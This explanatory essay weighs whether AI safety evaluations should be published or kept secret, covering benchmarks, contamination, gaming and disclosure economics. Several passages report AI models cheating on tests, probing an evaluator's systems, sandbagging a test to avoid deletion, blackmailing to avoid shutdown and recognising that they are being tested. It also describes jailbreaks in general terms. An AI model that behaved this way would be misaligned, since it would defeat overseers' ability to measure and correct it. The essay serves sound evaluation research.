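# Should AI safety evaluations be public ratings or proprietary secrets?

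## Which parts of an AI safety evaluation can be published or withheld

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something harmful. Developers use the results to decide whether a model is ready for release and what safeguards it needs. Governments, corporate buyers and researchers use them to judge the developers. A developer can train a model to pass a test whose questions are public, but outsiders need to see the results to tell a careful developer from a careless one. An evaluation has several parts, and different groups may see each of them. The dispute over whether openness or secrecy is worse often overlooks this and treats an evaluation as either entirely open or entirely closed.

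### Two examples, and who runs such tests

The simplest kind of safety evaluation tests whether a language model refuses harmful requests. The evaluator sends the model a list of them and counts how often it helps. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of technology companies and universities, runs a well-known test of this kind called AILuminate, and in 2026 it built a harder version. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent eight models 264 plainly worded requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm, from violent crime to defamation. Other language models, which the team had checked against human graders, marked each answer safe or unsafe. The team then sent the same requests disguised with jailbreaks, which are tricks of phrasing, such as role-play, that get round a model's safeguards. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

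An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a browser or an email program, to carry out a task in several steps. Counting refusals is not enough to evaluate an agent, because it may accept a criminal task and then fail at it. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) contains 110 such tasks, expanded to 440 with variants. In one, the user asks the agent to find a forger on the dark web and order a fake passport. The tools are simulated, so the search returns two invented sites and no real email is sent. A short program checks whether the agent used all three tools it needed, in the right order, and wrote to the right address. A second language model judges only whether the email asks for the passport. An agent that completes part of the task gets partial credit. Each task also has a harmless version (here, writing to a consulate about a lost passport), which helps to distinguish an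 agent that refuses from one that is incompetent.

AI developers do much of this testing themselves. According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), internal teams at the industry body's member firms carry out the risk assessment, and outsiders confirm or supplement it "where appropriate". Developers then publish some of the results in a system card, a technical report on a model's capabilities and safety testing. Anthropic, for instance, reported five cyber evaluations of Claude Opus 5 alongside outside testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Similar institutes exist elsewhere, and ten governments and blocs, including Kenya, Japan and the European Union, belong to a network that publishes common guidance on testing. Non-profits such as METR also test models, as do companies such as the security firm Gray Swan AI, which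 wrote the AgentHarm benchmark with AISI.

### The layers

Test items are the questions, tasks or scenarios given to a model, along with their answer keys. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) sorts tests by how openly they are released: fully public, public without the answers, open to researchers only, closed, or constantly renewed. Many tests combine these categories. MLCommons divides AILuminate's prompts, more than 24,000 in each language, into a public practice set and a private official set. The official set makes AILuminate a held-out test, meaning one whose items stay hidden from the developers of the models being tested.

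The evaluation design covers what a test should measure, how the evaluator scores it, and the evidence that the score measures what it is supposed to. Without the design, a reader cannot tell what a score of 90 means or whether it is good. Evaluators can also withhold the design. In August, Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the US government had settled how it would test advanced models but had not disclosed the framework document or the testing metrics.

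Evaluators often treat the scoring rule separately from the rest of the design. MLCommons publishes its rubric, its definition of a violation and the measured error rate of its automatic graders. It withholds the names of the grading models, their instructions and the cut-off, because a developer who knew all of these could tune a model to score well with the graders.

A rating is a published score or grade that lets outsiders compare products on one scale, and evaluators can choose how much detail to give. MLCommons gives each of the eight models an overall grade, but reports results for each kind of harm only as an average across all eight, because the graders still make too many mistakes for it to attach honest margins of error to finer results. Even with better graders, it expects never to publish more than the average for weapons of mass destruction. But child-safety experts advised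 that model-by-model results on child sexual exploitation would help the organisations that respond to it, and MLCommons expects to publish those.

An evaluator can publish or withhold margins of error. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's federal innovation department (ISED), gives the example of a model that succeeds on 83 of 100 questions. Its score on a new set of similar questions could plausibly fall anywhere from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87% may be no better.

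The full report behind the scores contains the methods, the evidence and whatever went wrong. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) discusses reviews in which outside evaluators work inside a developer's offices with access like an employee's. It distinguishes four levels of publicity: nothing, a bare statement that the review took place, a summary, and a detailed account. The contract may also let the developer cut passages or block the findings altogether. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research published a detailed report on an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, but their terms let OpenAI remove any non-public information except a description of the review's scope and terms. *Embedded Assessments* recommends detailed reports at least every quarter, with narrow redaction rights that would not cover a finding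 merely because it is unfavourable.

The last layer covers who the evaluator is, who pays it, and what else it does for the developer. ISED asks evaluators to declare these ties so that readers can decide whether they want a second opinion. Independent evaluation is hard to fund in practice. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* says that philanthropy has helped to fill the funding gap but is unpredictable and too small, and proposes that the leading developers pay into a common fund instead.

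### The audiences

ISED's guide names three audiences. The public needs enough information to understand a result. Trusted bodies, such as governments and designated networks of evaluators, can receive more sensitive material under controls. Developers may need the exact details of a failure to repair it. A working jailbreak shows most clearly why these audiences should be distinguished, since the details that help an engineer fix the flaw would also help a criminal exploit it.

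A plan to show results only to the authorities assumes that governments have access to the models, which they may not. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that the UK institute might not get to test the two companies' latest models. The institute can test models only if their developers consent.

A published test can end up in a model's training data, because developers train models on enormous quantities of text, much of it from the internet. The presence of test items or their answers in training data is called contamination. It can happen unintentionally, and a contaminated model may score higher than it would on questions that were not in its training data. Some test authors add a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers find the test and filter it out, but this works only if developers look for the marker and every copy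 of the test still carries it.

Keeping test questions off the internet does not fully protect them. Commercial models usually run on the developer's own servers, so an outside evaluator has to send the secret questions to the company that should not see them. The AgentHarm team held back 30% of its tasks and ran them only on its own cloud deployment of the models, which did not pass the inputs to the developers. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a more general remedy, in which the evaluator's questions and the developer's model both go, encrypted, into a sealed hardware environment where the test runs and neither side can read the other's secret. The developer's secret is the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a rival could copy.

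A model can also find the answers during the test. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, caught OpenAI's GPT-5 downloading a published solution to a hacking exercise and submitting the answer. CAISI distinguishes this from training-data contamination because it can happen even when the test is newer than the model. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a further complication. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that this recognition may change how a model behaves, and that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

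These choices matter because developers and models can game a test, raising the score without a matching improvement in what it should measure. A developer can game a jailbreak test without seeing the items. As Maple and colleagues point out, it could train a model to recognise what jailbreaks typically look like and refuse anything similar, including harmless requests. Models also game tests unprompted. In another CAISI test, GPT-4o had to knock out a server by exploiting a particular software flaw, but instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding. The automatic grader recorded a success. Only someone who read the transcript, the step-by-step record of what the model did, could see that it had not exploited the flaw, so readers who get only the score have to trust that someone has checked. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every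 model the institute checked tried some forbidden shortcut, and its staff now read transcripts by hand before they publish a capability result.

### One evaluation under four arrangements

A hypothetical example shows how these choices interact. A non-profit writes 400 requests for help with defrauding elderly people by telephone, such as requests for call scripts, forged bank letters and ways to imitate a grandchild's voice. It sends them to one model from each of three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar. Alder's model gives usable help with 16 (4%), Birch's with 36 (9%) and Cedar's with 88 (22%).

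Suppose the non-profit publishes everything on its website, including the requests, the grading program, every answer and the three scores. A university group reruns the test and finds a dozen requests that a bank's own fraud department might reasonably make, and the non-profit removes them. A company shopping for a telephone assistant picks Alder. A gang of swindlers studies the phrasings that worked on Cedar. A year later, Cedar's new model helps with only 2% of the requests. Cedar may have taught it to be careful about fraud in general, or the 400 requests may have got into its training data, by design or by accident, and it would still help with a fifth of any new ones. The published score would be the same in both cases, and testers could distinguish them only by using requests that Cedar had never seen.

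**Public scores with hidden test items.** In this version, the non-profit publishes the design, five sample requests and the scores, and withholds the rest. The company can still choose Alder. Cedar's improvement to 2% is much better evidence than before, provided Cedar did not save the requests when they first reached its servers. But the university group can no longer find the dozen bad requests, and Birch, which thinks its 9% is unfair, has nothing specific to object to. Readers must rely much more on the non-profit's competence and independence, so they would want to know about a large donation from Alder. NIST, the US standards agency, began a similar programme in July 2026, though for AI performance in general. It keeps the test data private and plans a public leaderboard that names each model and gives its score with a measure of uncertainty (NIST, 2026).

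The non-profit can send its full results only to a regulator and publish nothing. Officials can then read the worst answers in full, including those no responsible body would publish, and press Cedar to fix its model. The company choosing an assistant learns at most that a test took place, and may well buy from Cedar. Whether Cedar acts depends on the regulator's powers and its willingness to use them, and the company can't observe either. If taking part is voluntary, Cedar can also decline the next test.

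**If the developer keeps everything**, no non-profit is involved. Cedar writes its own 400 requests, and its engineers can study the 88 failures without worrying about a leak. They can also test ten versions of the model and announce only the best result, or announce nothing. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) argues that closed tests in general leave an incentive to try repeatedly in private and disclose the flattering results. Large developers seldom go this far. Anthropic, for example, published its own judgement that Claude Fable 5.1 poses a low risk in automated AI research, and added that METR's outside testing was consistent with it. Readers of such a statement get the developer's conclusion and some support for it, but not what they would need to repeat the test.

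### The four positions

The main positions differ over which parts of an evaluation to disclose, and to whom. Defenders of secret tests want to keep developers from preparing for them, so that a good score remains meaningful. Supporters of public ratings want comparable scores published so that customers, investors and regulators can favour the safer developers. Others would share the results only with regulators or chosen reviewers, who could see sensitive findings in full and act on them. A fourth group would keep the test items secret but publish the design and the scores. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, makes roughly this distinction between a test's content and its design.

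## The case for keeping the tests secret

People who want to keep safety tests secret worry that developers will study for them. Their argument has three premises. Developers gain from high scores, so they work to raise them. A developer that knows what is in a test can raise its score without making its model safer. Without that knowledge, it can score well only by making the model safer across everything the test might cover. If all three hold, testers should keep the contents of their tests secret.

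In *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, Gal (2024) imagines a competition to build the safest AI cooking instructor. The organisers publish some safety questions with their answers, such as whether to use your fingers to get chips out of boiling oil. Every entrant makes sure its system answers those questions correctly, so all the systems get perfect scores, but some may still tell a cook to take a cake out of the oven with bare hands. Gal, an Oxford computer scientist who advised the British taskforce that became AISI, would score the systems on questions that no entrant has seen.

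### Whether developers work for the score

Gal advises testers to "always assume your evaluation setting is adversarial", based partly on running competitions. In one, research teams submitted AI systems that marked tumours on brain scans and showed where they were unsure. Entrants had an incentive to look for loopholes in the safety metric that would raise their scores without making the tools safer, and the organisers revised the metric for the following year.

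Commercial developers have more at stake. Truong and colleagues point to the attention and investment that a place at the top of a leaderboard can bring. But leaderboards mostly rank models by ability. A good safety score benefits a developer only if a customer, an investor or a regulator acts on it. Otherwise, the developer has little reason to game the test, and there is little reason to keep it secret. Some damage can still happen without a motive, though, since developers can contaminate a model by accident and models can cheat without being asked to.

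### What a developer can do with a test it knows

The best-documented case of a spoiled AI test is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source software projects. The model receives a description of a bug and the unrepaired code, and must write a fix that passes hidden checks. The benchmark tests programming rather than safety, but OpenAI tracks this kind of ability under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that guides its decisions about dangerous capabilities.

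OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the test. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task and could change its approach between them, while another model judged how much the answers revealed. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced both when given only a task's ID number. This could happen without anyone cheating, because the bugs and their fixes come from public projects that many model developers use as training data.

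The contamination mattered more because the test had flaws. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many of the automatic checks rejected correct repairs because they required details that the problem description never mentioned. A model that had seen the original repair could supply those details from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled a parameter that the checks required and roughly which software version had introduced it. OpenAI does not estimate how many points contamination added overall. Truong and colleagues cite a small comparison that suggests the effect can be large. GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones.

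A model trained on a leaked answer early on can forget it as it trains on other text, so finding a test in the training data does not prove that the score is inflated. A tester has to check what the finished model can still recall, as OpenAI did.

SWE-Bench Pro is weaker evidence for secrecy. OpenAI had recommended this newer test, in which its probes found less contamination. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, mainly because it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. By then, the best models' scores on the public part of the test had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' own records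 of past changes. Keeping the tasks private would have made that copying harder, but a secret test can also have broken tasks, and outsiders are less likely to find them.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to train Claude Sonnet 4 not to misbehave in fictional dilemmas, where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Across three such tests, the model misbehaved in 22% of runs on average. The team generated thousands of new dilemmas with a similar structure and trained the model on examples in which an AI resisted the temptation, which reduced the rate to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the example answers also reasoned about ethics, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data.

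The team had almost solved the problem as the test measured it, but this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader set of automated audits. The team calls such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it in general. Anthropic had also trained a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on dilemmas of this kind. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

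The team got a better result by training Sonnet 4 to advise people facing their own ethical dilemmas. Although this data looked much less like the test, it matched the best result on the test dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on the broader audit.

The experiment supports the second premise, but it means testers must hide more than defenders of secrecy sometimes suppose. The team trained on new dilemmas of the same kind as the test and never needed the exact items. The same method could have been used against a tester who hid every item but described the type of dilemma in detail. The audits stayed informative because the training had not been aimed at them. A tester who fears this sort of preparation may therefore have to hide some of the evaluation design too, but readers need the design to understand the score. The evidence is also limited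 because it comes from one company, mostly from experiments on older models, and the company wrote both the audits and the training data.

Preparing for a known test can also improve safety. Kutasov and colleagues think it sensible to train directly against a narrow fault, such as susceptibility to one particular jailbreak. A working jailbreak is itself a hazard, so closing it makes the model safer even if the developer learned of it from the test. Similarly, carmakers that strengthened only the driver's side, because a crash test struck only that side, still protected drivers. The blackmail dilemmas, however, stand in for a much larger range of situations, and nobody expects a model to meet those exact scenes, so correcting its behavior only in the dilemmas does very little to make it safer.

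### Whether secrecy makes developers fix everything

The third premise is intuitive but may not always hold. Students who don't know what will be on an exam might study the whole syllabus, or they might decide it is too long and study none of it.

In *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), the Stanford economist Lazear starts with a city that must decide whether to tell drivers where its police are. There are *Z* miles of road and *G* officers, who can each watch one mile. A driver gains *V* from speeding on a mile and pays a fine *K* if caught. When the officers' positions are secret, the chance of meeting one on any given mile is *G/Z*, so the expected fine is *KG/Z*. The driver speeds everywhere if that is less than *V* and nowhere if it is more.

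When the city announces the positions, drivers slow down on the *G* patrolled miles, provided that the fine exceeds the gain, and speed on all the others. Announcing is therefore better when

*KG/Z < V < K*.

The fine then deters someone who is certain to be caught, but not someone who probably won't be. If *KG/Z* is greater than *V*, secrecy is better because it stops speeding on every road.

An exam with *m* questions on a syllabus of *n* items has the same structure. *V* is now the effort of learning an item, and *K* is what the student loses by not knowing an item the examiner asks about. Announcing the questions produces more learning than keeping them secret when *mK/n < V < K*.

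The same reasoning applies to an AI developer. Suppose a model has 100 hazards, each of which costs the developer 1 unit to fix, and a test covers 20 of them. The penalty for a failed item might be lost sales or a delayed release.

| Penalty per failed item | Expected penalty per unfixed hazard if the test is secret | Hazards fixed under a secret test | Hazards fixed under an announced test |
|---|---|---|---|
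| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0 | 20 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 100 | 20 |

With a penalty of 4 units per failed item, a developer that fixes nothing can expect to fail 20 items and lose 80 units. Fixing all 100 hazards would cost 100 units, so under a secret test the developer fixes nothing. If it knows which 20 hazards the test covers, it fixes those, spending 20 units to avoid losing 80. With a penalty of 6, fixing nothing would cost 120 units, so under a secret test the developer fixes all 100 hazards. The threshold is a penalty of 5. Wider coverage has the same effect as a higher penalty. With a penalty of 4, the developer would fix everything if the secret test covered more than 25 of the hazards.

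The tester can also announce part of the range. Lazear mentions that on the July 4 weekend of 2004 the California Highway Patrol told television viewers it would be checking for drunk drivers along 250 miles of one motorway, but not where the patrols would be. In the AI example, with the penalty at 4, the tester could name 40 hazards and say it will draw its 20 items from them. Each named hazard has an even chance of appearing, so the expected penalty is 2 and the developer fixes all 40. The developer would still fix all of them if the tester named 79, because the expected penalty would be just above 1, but at 81 it would fall just below 1 and the developer would fix none. A tester could do much better this way than with full disclosure or full secrecy, but it would need a good idea of the developer's costs and should probably leave a margin.

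Costs also vary from one hazard to another. At a penalty of 4, a secret test would persuade the developer to fix every hazard that costs less than 0.8 and ignore the rest. Lazear concludes that examiners should announce difficult material and can be vague about easy material. Young children get a list of the ten words in Friday's spelling test, while graduate students may learn only the general subject area. By the same logic, if one hazard is especially expensive to remove, a regulator may have to tell developers that it will definitely test for that hazard.

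Coverage of 20% is generous for AI, because people can misuse a model in an enormous number of ways and a test can try only a few. If a test covered 20 hazards out of 10,000, the penalty for each failure would have to be more than 500 times the cost of a fix before secrecy deterred anything. A regulator that could block a release might impose a penalty that large, but a poor result in a league table probably wouldn't be enough.

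However, the model treats each fix as separate, and Lazear admits that learning isn't like that, because someone who has mastered algebra finds calculus easier. If one change to an AI model can remove many hazards, secrecy looks better. Suppose the developer in the example could buy a general fix for all 100 hazards for 50 units. With a penalty of 4, a secret test would now be enough to make the developer buy it, because doing nothing would still cost 80. An announced test would still lead to only the 20 narrow fixes, which together cost less than the general one. A secret test would therefore remove more hazards than an announced one at any penalty above 2.5.

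Anthropic's advice-giving data suggests that broad fixes of this kind exist. But the broad fix needed less data than the narrow one, which complicates the argument, because a developer that knew this in advance would choose the broad fix even for a public test. Anthropic tried the narrow fix first because it seemed the obvious choice.

Secrecy has a clearer advantage when another assumption fails, that passing an announced test means the problem is fixed. The assumption holds for a driver who slows down on a patrolled mile and for a child who learns to spell the ten words. But a model that has memorised the safe answer to a published question may still give a dangerous answer when the question is reworded. If the tester announces the exact items, the 20 fixes in the table may not be real fixes. Naming the hazards while hiding the items reduces this problem, though Anthropic's experiment shows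 that it doesn't remove it.

### Hidden weights and random tests

A tester can publish what it measures without revealing how much each part counts. Truong and colleagues describe a 2018 model by the economists Ederer, Holden and Meyer, in which an employer rewards a worker on several measures of performance but hides their weights, saying only that it will choose at random between two sets. An AI rating body might similarly combine a fraud test with a weapons test and announce that one will count for three-quarters of the grade, without saying which. A developer that knew the weights could put most of its effort where points were easiest to earn, but not knowing them gives it a reason to work on both tests.

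Secret tests can beat the best open scheme, but only if the developer dislikes risk and knows more than the tester about which hazards it can fix easily. Most AI companies probably do know more. A developer that cared only about its average score would still work on the hazards that were easiest to fix and accept the chance of a bad grade. Large companies with a reputation to protect may dislike that risk, while a small one that needs a spectacular result to attract investors may not.

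Braverman and Garg studied people who change themselves to get a favourable decision from an automated system. They measured the system's efficiency as its accuracy minus what people spend on these changes, and showed in 2020 that efficiency cannot reach its maximum without some randomness. Truong and colleagues compare this to a hidden test that changes from run to run, so the same model may score differently each time. That randomness disappears if the developer knows the test items in advance.

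But Braverman and Garg call simple secrecy impractical because some information "is bound to leak over time" and because people increasingly want to know how algorithms judge them. Testers could keep some of the uncertainty by drawing items at random from a large published bank, provided that the bank was too big to memorise, which for a language model means very big.

A weakness of these theories is that they must assume whether developers will respond by gaming the tests or by improving. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that openness can work better than secrecy if people use the information to improve. Uncertainty about a test can also make developers too cautious. Leitner and Williams find that banks facing a secret stress test may avoid worthwhile investments for fear of failing. Similarly, an AI developer facing a secret test of refusals might train its model to turn down harmless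 requests.

### How secret tests fail

Secret tests become less reliable with repeated use. Gal points out that competition entrants can overfit to a hidden test even if they learn only whether each attempt scored better than the last. With enough attempts, they can keep whatever changes happen to suit those items. Competition organisers therefore often keep two hidden sets, one for the running leaderboard and another for the final result. A safety tester that lets developers return repeatedly would need to do something similar or keep writing new items.

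Models can also cheat on items they have never seen. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in late 2025, describe how the centre used an AI tool to search its old transcripts for cheating, meaning solving a task in a way that defeats the purpose of the measurement. Staff then checked the successful cases by hand. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises from past competitions, models found the answer online in 0.3% of runs. On SWE-bench Verified, they looked up newer code in 0.1% of runs and disabled checks in the software in 0.2%. These figures are lower bounds because the tool may have missed some cases.

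The highest rate, 4.8%, came from CVE-Bench, the test in which GPT-4o flooded a server with data instead of exploiting its software flaw. CAISI used its own unpublished version, with some private tasks. The secrecy did not help, because the grading program checked only the effect of the attack. Several models exploited the same weak tasks. The sample was only 15 tasks, but it shows that hiding a test from developers does not fix a badly written grader. Secrecy works better against models that look up answers. CAISI recounts that when the evaluation company Scale AI blocked models from a website that hosts many public tests, their performance fell by about 15%.

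Models try to cheat much more often than they succeed. In AISI's hacking tests, according to The Decoder, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of 475 runs, and Claude Mythos Preview, which had the lowest rate of the five models, tried in 7.8%. AISI found no clear relation between a model's ability and how often it tried. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic got a different result when they rewrote common tests so that models could pass only by cheating. CAISI reports that some leading models cheated in most cases, and that more capable models generally did so more often. Unlike the rewritten tests, AISI's had honest solutions, and a model that can solve a task honestly has less reason to cheat.

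In one of AISI's cases, the institute had mistakenly made a hacking task impossible to solve. The model wrote a program and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage and leaked nothing, but could have succeeded against less secure systems. Anyone who keeps test items private therefore has to protect them from the models as well as from the models' developers.

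### When the model recognises the test

Even a secret test has to be shown to the model. If the model can tell that it is being tested, it may behave as its developer wants during the test and differently afterward. Volkswagen's engines similarly cut their pollution only in laboratory tests.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well twelve models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary conversations and programming sessions. The models read the transcripts and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether someone was likely to act on the response or only score it. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model, because wording that worked well on one could work badly on another.

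The models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6), on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that if you gave Opus 4.6 a random test transcript and a random real one, it would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. In the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested did best. Those companies have since released stronger models, which will be better at telling tests from real transcripts if the pattern has held.

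The figures need some care because Li and colleagues asked the models outright, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. The result also depends on which model wrote the transcripts. Every model judged real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 more lifelike than those with other models, which suggests that style affects the judgement. The suite also includes well-known public tests, so some of the recognition may come from having read about them. New, secret items would prevent this. Kutasov and colleagues addressed the same worry by using models whose initial training had ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios. But a model can still recognise a secret test if the situation is contrived or the person asking the question obviously knows the answer.

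Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and there is some evidence that it can. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test containing a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers but then submitted a failing test. The set-up was artificial, and one case can't show how often this happens. Li and colleagues also cite experiments in which models' safety-related behaviour changed when researchers altered the internal signals connected with recognising a test.

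Safety tests can err in either direction. A model will look safer than it is if it behaves well because it is being watched, or if it hides an ability during a capability test. It may look more dangerous than it is if it realises the scene is simulated and does something harmful because nothing real depends on it. Testers can't correct a score unless they know which of these happened, and they may not be able to tell from the model's written reasoning.

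Li and colleagues want testers to report both the safety results and how easily models recognise each test. A tester could do this for a secret test without publishing any of the items. A good score on a test that models easily recognise is weaker evidence of how they behave with real users, even if the tester has kept the items from the developer.

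## The case for public safety ratings

Even an accurate score on a secret test does not help customers unless someone publishes it. Supporters of public ratings argue that AI developers earn little by making their models safer because buyers cannot tell which models are safe. If every model were graded on the same scale, developers of safer models could charge more or win customers from rivals. Outsiders could also check developers' claims about themselves, and developers could no longer report only the tests they pass.

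### Why hidden safety earns nothing

The argument goes back to *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which used second-hand cars as an example. An owner knows whether a car is good or a lemon (American slang for a bad car), but a buyer doesn't, so both kinds sell at the same price. *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure* (Autor, 2004) supposes that a good used car is worth $2,000 to a buyer and a lemon $1,000, and that their owners would accept $1,600 and $800 respectively. If 40% of the cars are lemons, a random car is worth $1,600 to a buyer, just enough for owners of good cars to sell. If 50% are lemons, it is worth only $1,500, so the owners of good cars keep them. Buyers realise that only lemons are left, and the price falls to $1,000 or less.

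Akerlof's reasoning also applies to AI developers, although they, unlike car owners, choose how good their product will be. When buyers judge a product by the average for its kind, most of the reward for good quality goes to the sellers as a group. Suppose ten developers of equal size sell subscriptions, and a safer model costs $4 more per customer to provide but is worth $10 more to that customer. If one developer makes its model safer, the average value across the industry rises by $1. If customers know only that average, all ten developers can charge $1 more, and the one that made the improvement earns $3 less per customer than before. If a rating showed which model had improved, its developer could charge up to $10 more and keep as much as $6.

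Customers can learn something from experience, but Dranove and Jin (2010) point out in *Quality Disclosure and Certification* that buyers often cannot trace a failure to a defect. A driver whose brakes wear out early may not know why, and a company whose AI assistant leaks private data may not be able to tell whether the model or the company's own settings caused the leak. Warranties are of limited help because they tend to cover complete failure rather than degrees of quality.

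Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested how people choose among AI systems when some are poor. In one task, participants had ten rounds to spot fake hotel reviews, and in each round they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems. Without information about the systems, participants used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad ones were common, and they learned little from round to round. A label showing each system's accuracy helped them avoid the bad ones, even though it left out another aspect of quality. The benefit was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems, but it shrank when bad systems dominated the market.

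The experiment suggests that buyers can use a simple rating. It cannot show whether developers would respond, because the sellers were simulated. It also measured accuracy, which benefits the buyer, whereas an unsafe model often harms strangers. A firm that buys a telephone assistant gains nothing directly when the same model refuses to help swindlers. Unless the firm cares about its reputation or legal liability, a rating rewards this kind of safety only if someone who bears the cost of the harm, such as an insurer, acts on it.

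### Why developers might publish their scores anyway

If safety sells, the safest developers should want to publish their scores without being told to. Economists have shown that, under certain conditions, nearly all the others would then have to publish theirs too, a result called unravelling. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller whose boxes each contain between 0 and 100 apples. The seller may stay silent about the number but may not lie. A buyer should assume that an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more. By the same logic, "at least six" means exactly six. Milgrom reached a similar result in the same year.

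With several sellers, the process happens in steps. Suppose five AI developers have true safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and buyers assume that any developer that hasn't disclosed its score has the average score of all those that haven't.

| Step | Scores still unpublished | What buyers assume about a silent developer | Who publishes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50 | 90 and 70 |
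| 2 | 50, 30, 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 3 | 30, 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | Nobody |

The last developer gains nothing by publishing its score, but buyers can work it out once the others have published. As Dranove and Jin note, if real markets behaved like this, a law forcing developers to publish would be a needless expense.

This works only if buyers can verify the scores. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a doctor's claim to be the world's best ulcer doctor. A developer's claim that its new model is its safest is more like the doctor's.

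Publishing must also be free. If it cost each developer the equivalent of 15 points, the developer with a score of 30 would stay silent, because publishing would leave it with 15 and silence would be worth 20.

Buyers also have to notice when a developer stays silent and draw the right conclusion. Suppose publishing is free again, but half the buyers assume that any silent developer scores 50 and the other half assume 20. The average assumption is 35, so the developer that scores 30 again has no reason to publish. In both cases, buyers cannot tell the two least safe developers apart.

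Dranove and Jin list further conditions, including that buyers agree on what quality is and will pay something for any improvement. They also note that cigarette makers were reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even if some brands were less harmful than others, because the news would have hurt sales of every brand. An AI developer might similarly hesitate to advertise that its model helps with fewer crimes than a rival's does.

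### When restaurants could choose

*Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) studied a scheme in Maricopa County, Arizona, that came fairly close to the theory's conditions. From October 2011, inspectors began each unannounced restaurant inspection by asking the manager whether the restaurant wanted a letter grade, from A to D, posted on the county's website. Grading was free, and the inspection went ahead either way. If the manager declined, the website showed "not participating" but still listed every violation and explained how to turn violations into a grade. A determined diner could therefore work out the grade.

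Restaurants agreed to post their grade in only 58% of about 65,000 inspections. The rate was 66% for an A, 49% for a B and 30% for a C or D, so cleaner restaurants were more willing to post, as the theory predicts. But A grades were so common that they still made up 49% of the results restaurants chose not to post. A diner who assumed that a restaurant without a posted grade had a dirty kitchen would have been wrong about half the time.

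Some of the cleanest restaurants also chose not to post their grades. Among those that qualified for an A at their latest inspection, about 60% of the stronger ones posted it, compared with 67% of the weaker ones. Bederson and colleagues attribute this partly to countersignalling, in which a high-quality seller stays silent to distinguish itself from merely good ones. For example, a job candidate who expects a glowing reference may not mention good marks that many weaker candidates also have.

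Bederson and colleagues do not think the results refute the general theory. Managers had to decide before they knew the grade, some may have accepted the default, and diners needed an extra click and some arithmetic to work out a hidden grade. But these frictions are ordinary, and any voluntary scheme is likely to have some.

AI developers may find it easier to stay silent because they can often see a result before deciding whether to publish it, and outsiders have no public list of violations to consult. But there are only a few leading developers, so their silence is easier to notice than a restaurant's. Some stay silent anyway. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that four of nine companies did not answer the survey for one set of published safety grades.

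### Compulsory ratings on a common scale

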